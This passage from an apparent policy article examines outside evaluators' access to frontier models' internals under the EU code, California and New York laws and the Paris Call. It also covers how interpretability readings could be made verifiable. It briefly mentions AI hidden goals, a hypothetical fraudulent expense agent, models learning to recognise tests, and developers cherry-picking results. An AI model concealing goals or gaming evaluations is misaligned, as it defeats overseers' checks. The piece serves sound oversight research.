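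The pilot is still narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, a contrast drawn in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a different training run could usually ask colleagues about it, whereas METR's first assessment covers only the run in its agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A pilot of six weeks or four months can't test whether a company would accept that.

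### What laws and declarations require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring access to a model's internals. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock (2026) writes that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. Charnock proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and believes that they match the code's different standards. If that reading is right, the code can call for access to activations in some cases. But until somebody settles what counts as appropriate, a developer can argue that its evaluators need much less.

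The main American state laws require less. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives outsiders a right to inspect a model's activations. Brundage and colleagues find that both laws only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, a category in which the researchers include hidden goals and loss of control, while the European code covers it fully.

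In November 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that sign it commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). This commitment doesn't mention activations or weights, so a company that gives evaluators only black-box access could sign it without changing anything.

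The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries as signatories on the day of signing. The Dutch version a day later listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at that time. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

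Its signatories do, however, agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which might include test protocols. If developers put the details of their readings there, outsiders checking them could at least compare different companies' methods.

### What would make a reading checkable

Access alone isn't enough to check a result. Brundage and colleagues say that many evaluations use private prompts or undocumented settings, and that small differences in method or model version can change the outcome. Public reports often omit these details, which makes the results nearly impossible for others to verify. Readings of a model's middle layers have all these problems, and the tool used to make them can also be wrong.

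A developer might say that its expense agent is honest because a J-lens showed no sign of fraud in the middle layers. To let others check this, the developer would first have to publish the tool, including its code and the passages used to compute the lens. Others would need the exact lens because the J-lens and the R-lens can give different words for the same activation.

The developer would also have to name every layer and text position it examined, including those where it found nothing. What a tool finds can depend on the layer, so a developer that tried ten layers and reported only the cleanest one could make a flawed model look sound. It could do the same by changing the list of alarming words, or the number of hits needed to raise an alarm, after seeing the results.

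Publishing the prompts is harder, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn to recognise the test. The developer could publish some of them and show the rest only to evaluators. Before running the test, it could also publish a hash of the full set, which is a short code computed from the file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash, so evaluators could confirm that no prompts had been swapped by checking that the file they receive has the same hash.

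Examples need a selection rule because a long transcript contains enough activations to illustrate almost anything. If "fraud" turned up by accident at one position in 1,000, a transcript of a million tokens would contain about 1,000 accidental examples at a single layer. A company could publish only the five most striking ones, or only five clean passages. Lindsey and colleagues followed a better practice by reporting how often their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. It also helps to publish randomly chosen examples alongside the striking ones.

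To know how much a clean result means, readers need more than a complete and honest account of the procedure. The developer would have to publish the whole procedure's error rates, for both missed flaws and false alarms, with the number of models tested for each. It should also say how it made the flawed models, so that readers can judge whether their flaws resemble the fault in question.

The last requirement is an open model on which outsiders can repeat the work. Nanda's team showed with Qwen that this is realistic for the J-lens, and it can reveal failures that results on Claude alone could not. Repeating the work on an open model tests the method but can't confirm what any particular activation in Claude contained.

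To check readings of a closed model, an evaluator inside the company would have to rerun some of them. Suppose the developer has published 1,000 readings, and the evaluator reruns 60 at random and gets the same words each time. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the published readings would come out differently. The evaluator would need to confirm that it's the right model and choose the sample without the developer's help, but wouldn't have to take any weights or activations out of the building. METR's team at Anthropic and the evaluators at OpenAI are well placed to do this if their access includes activations.
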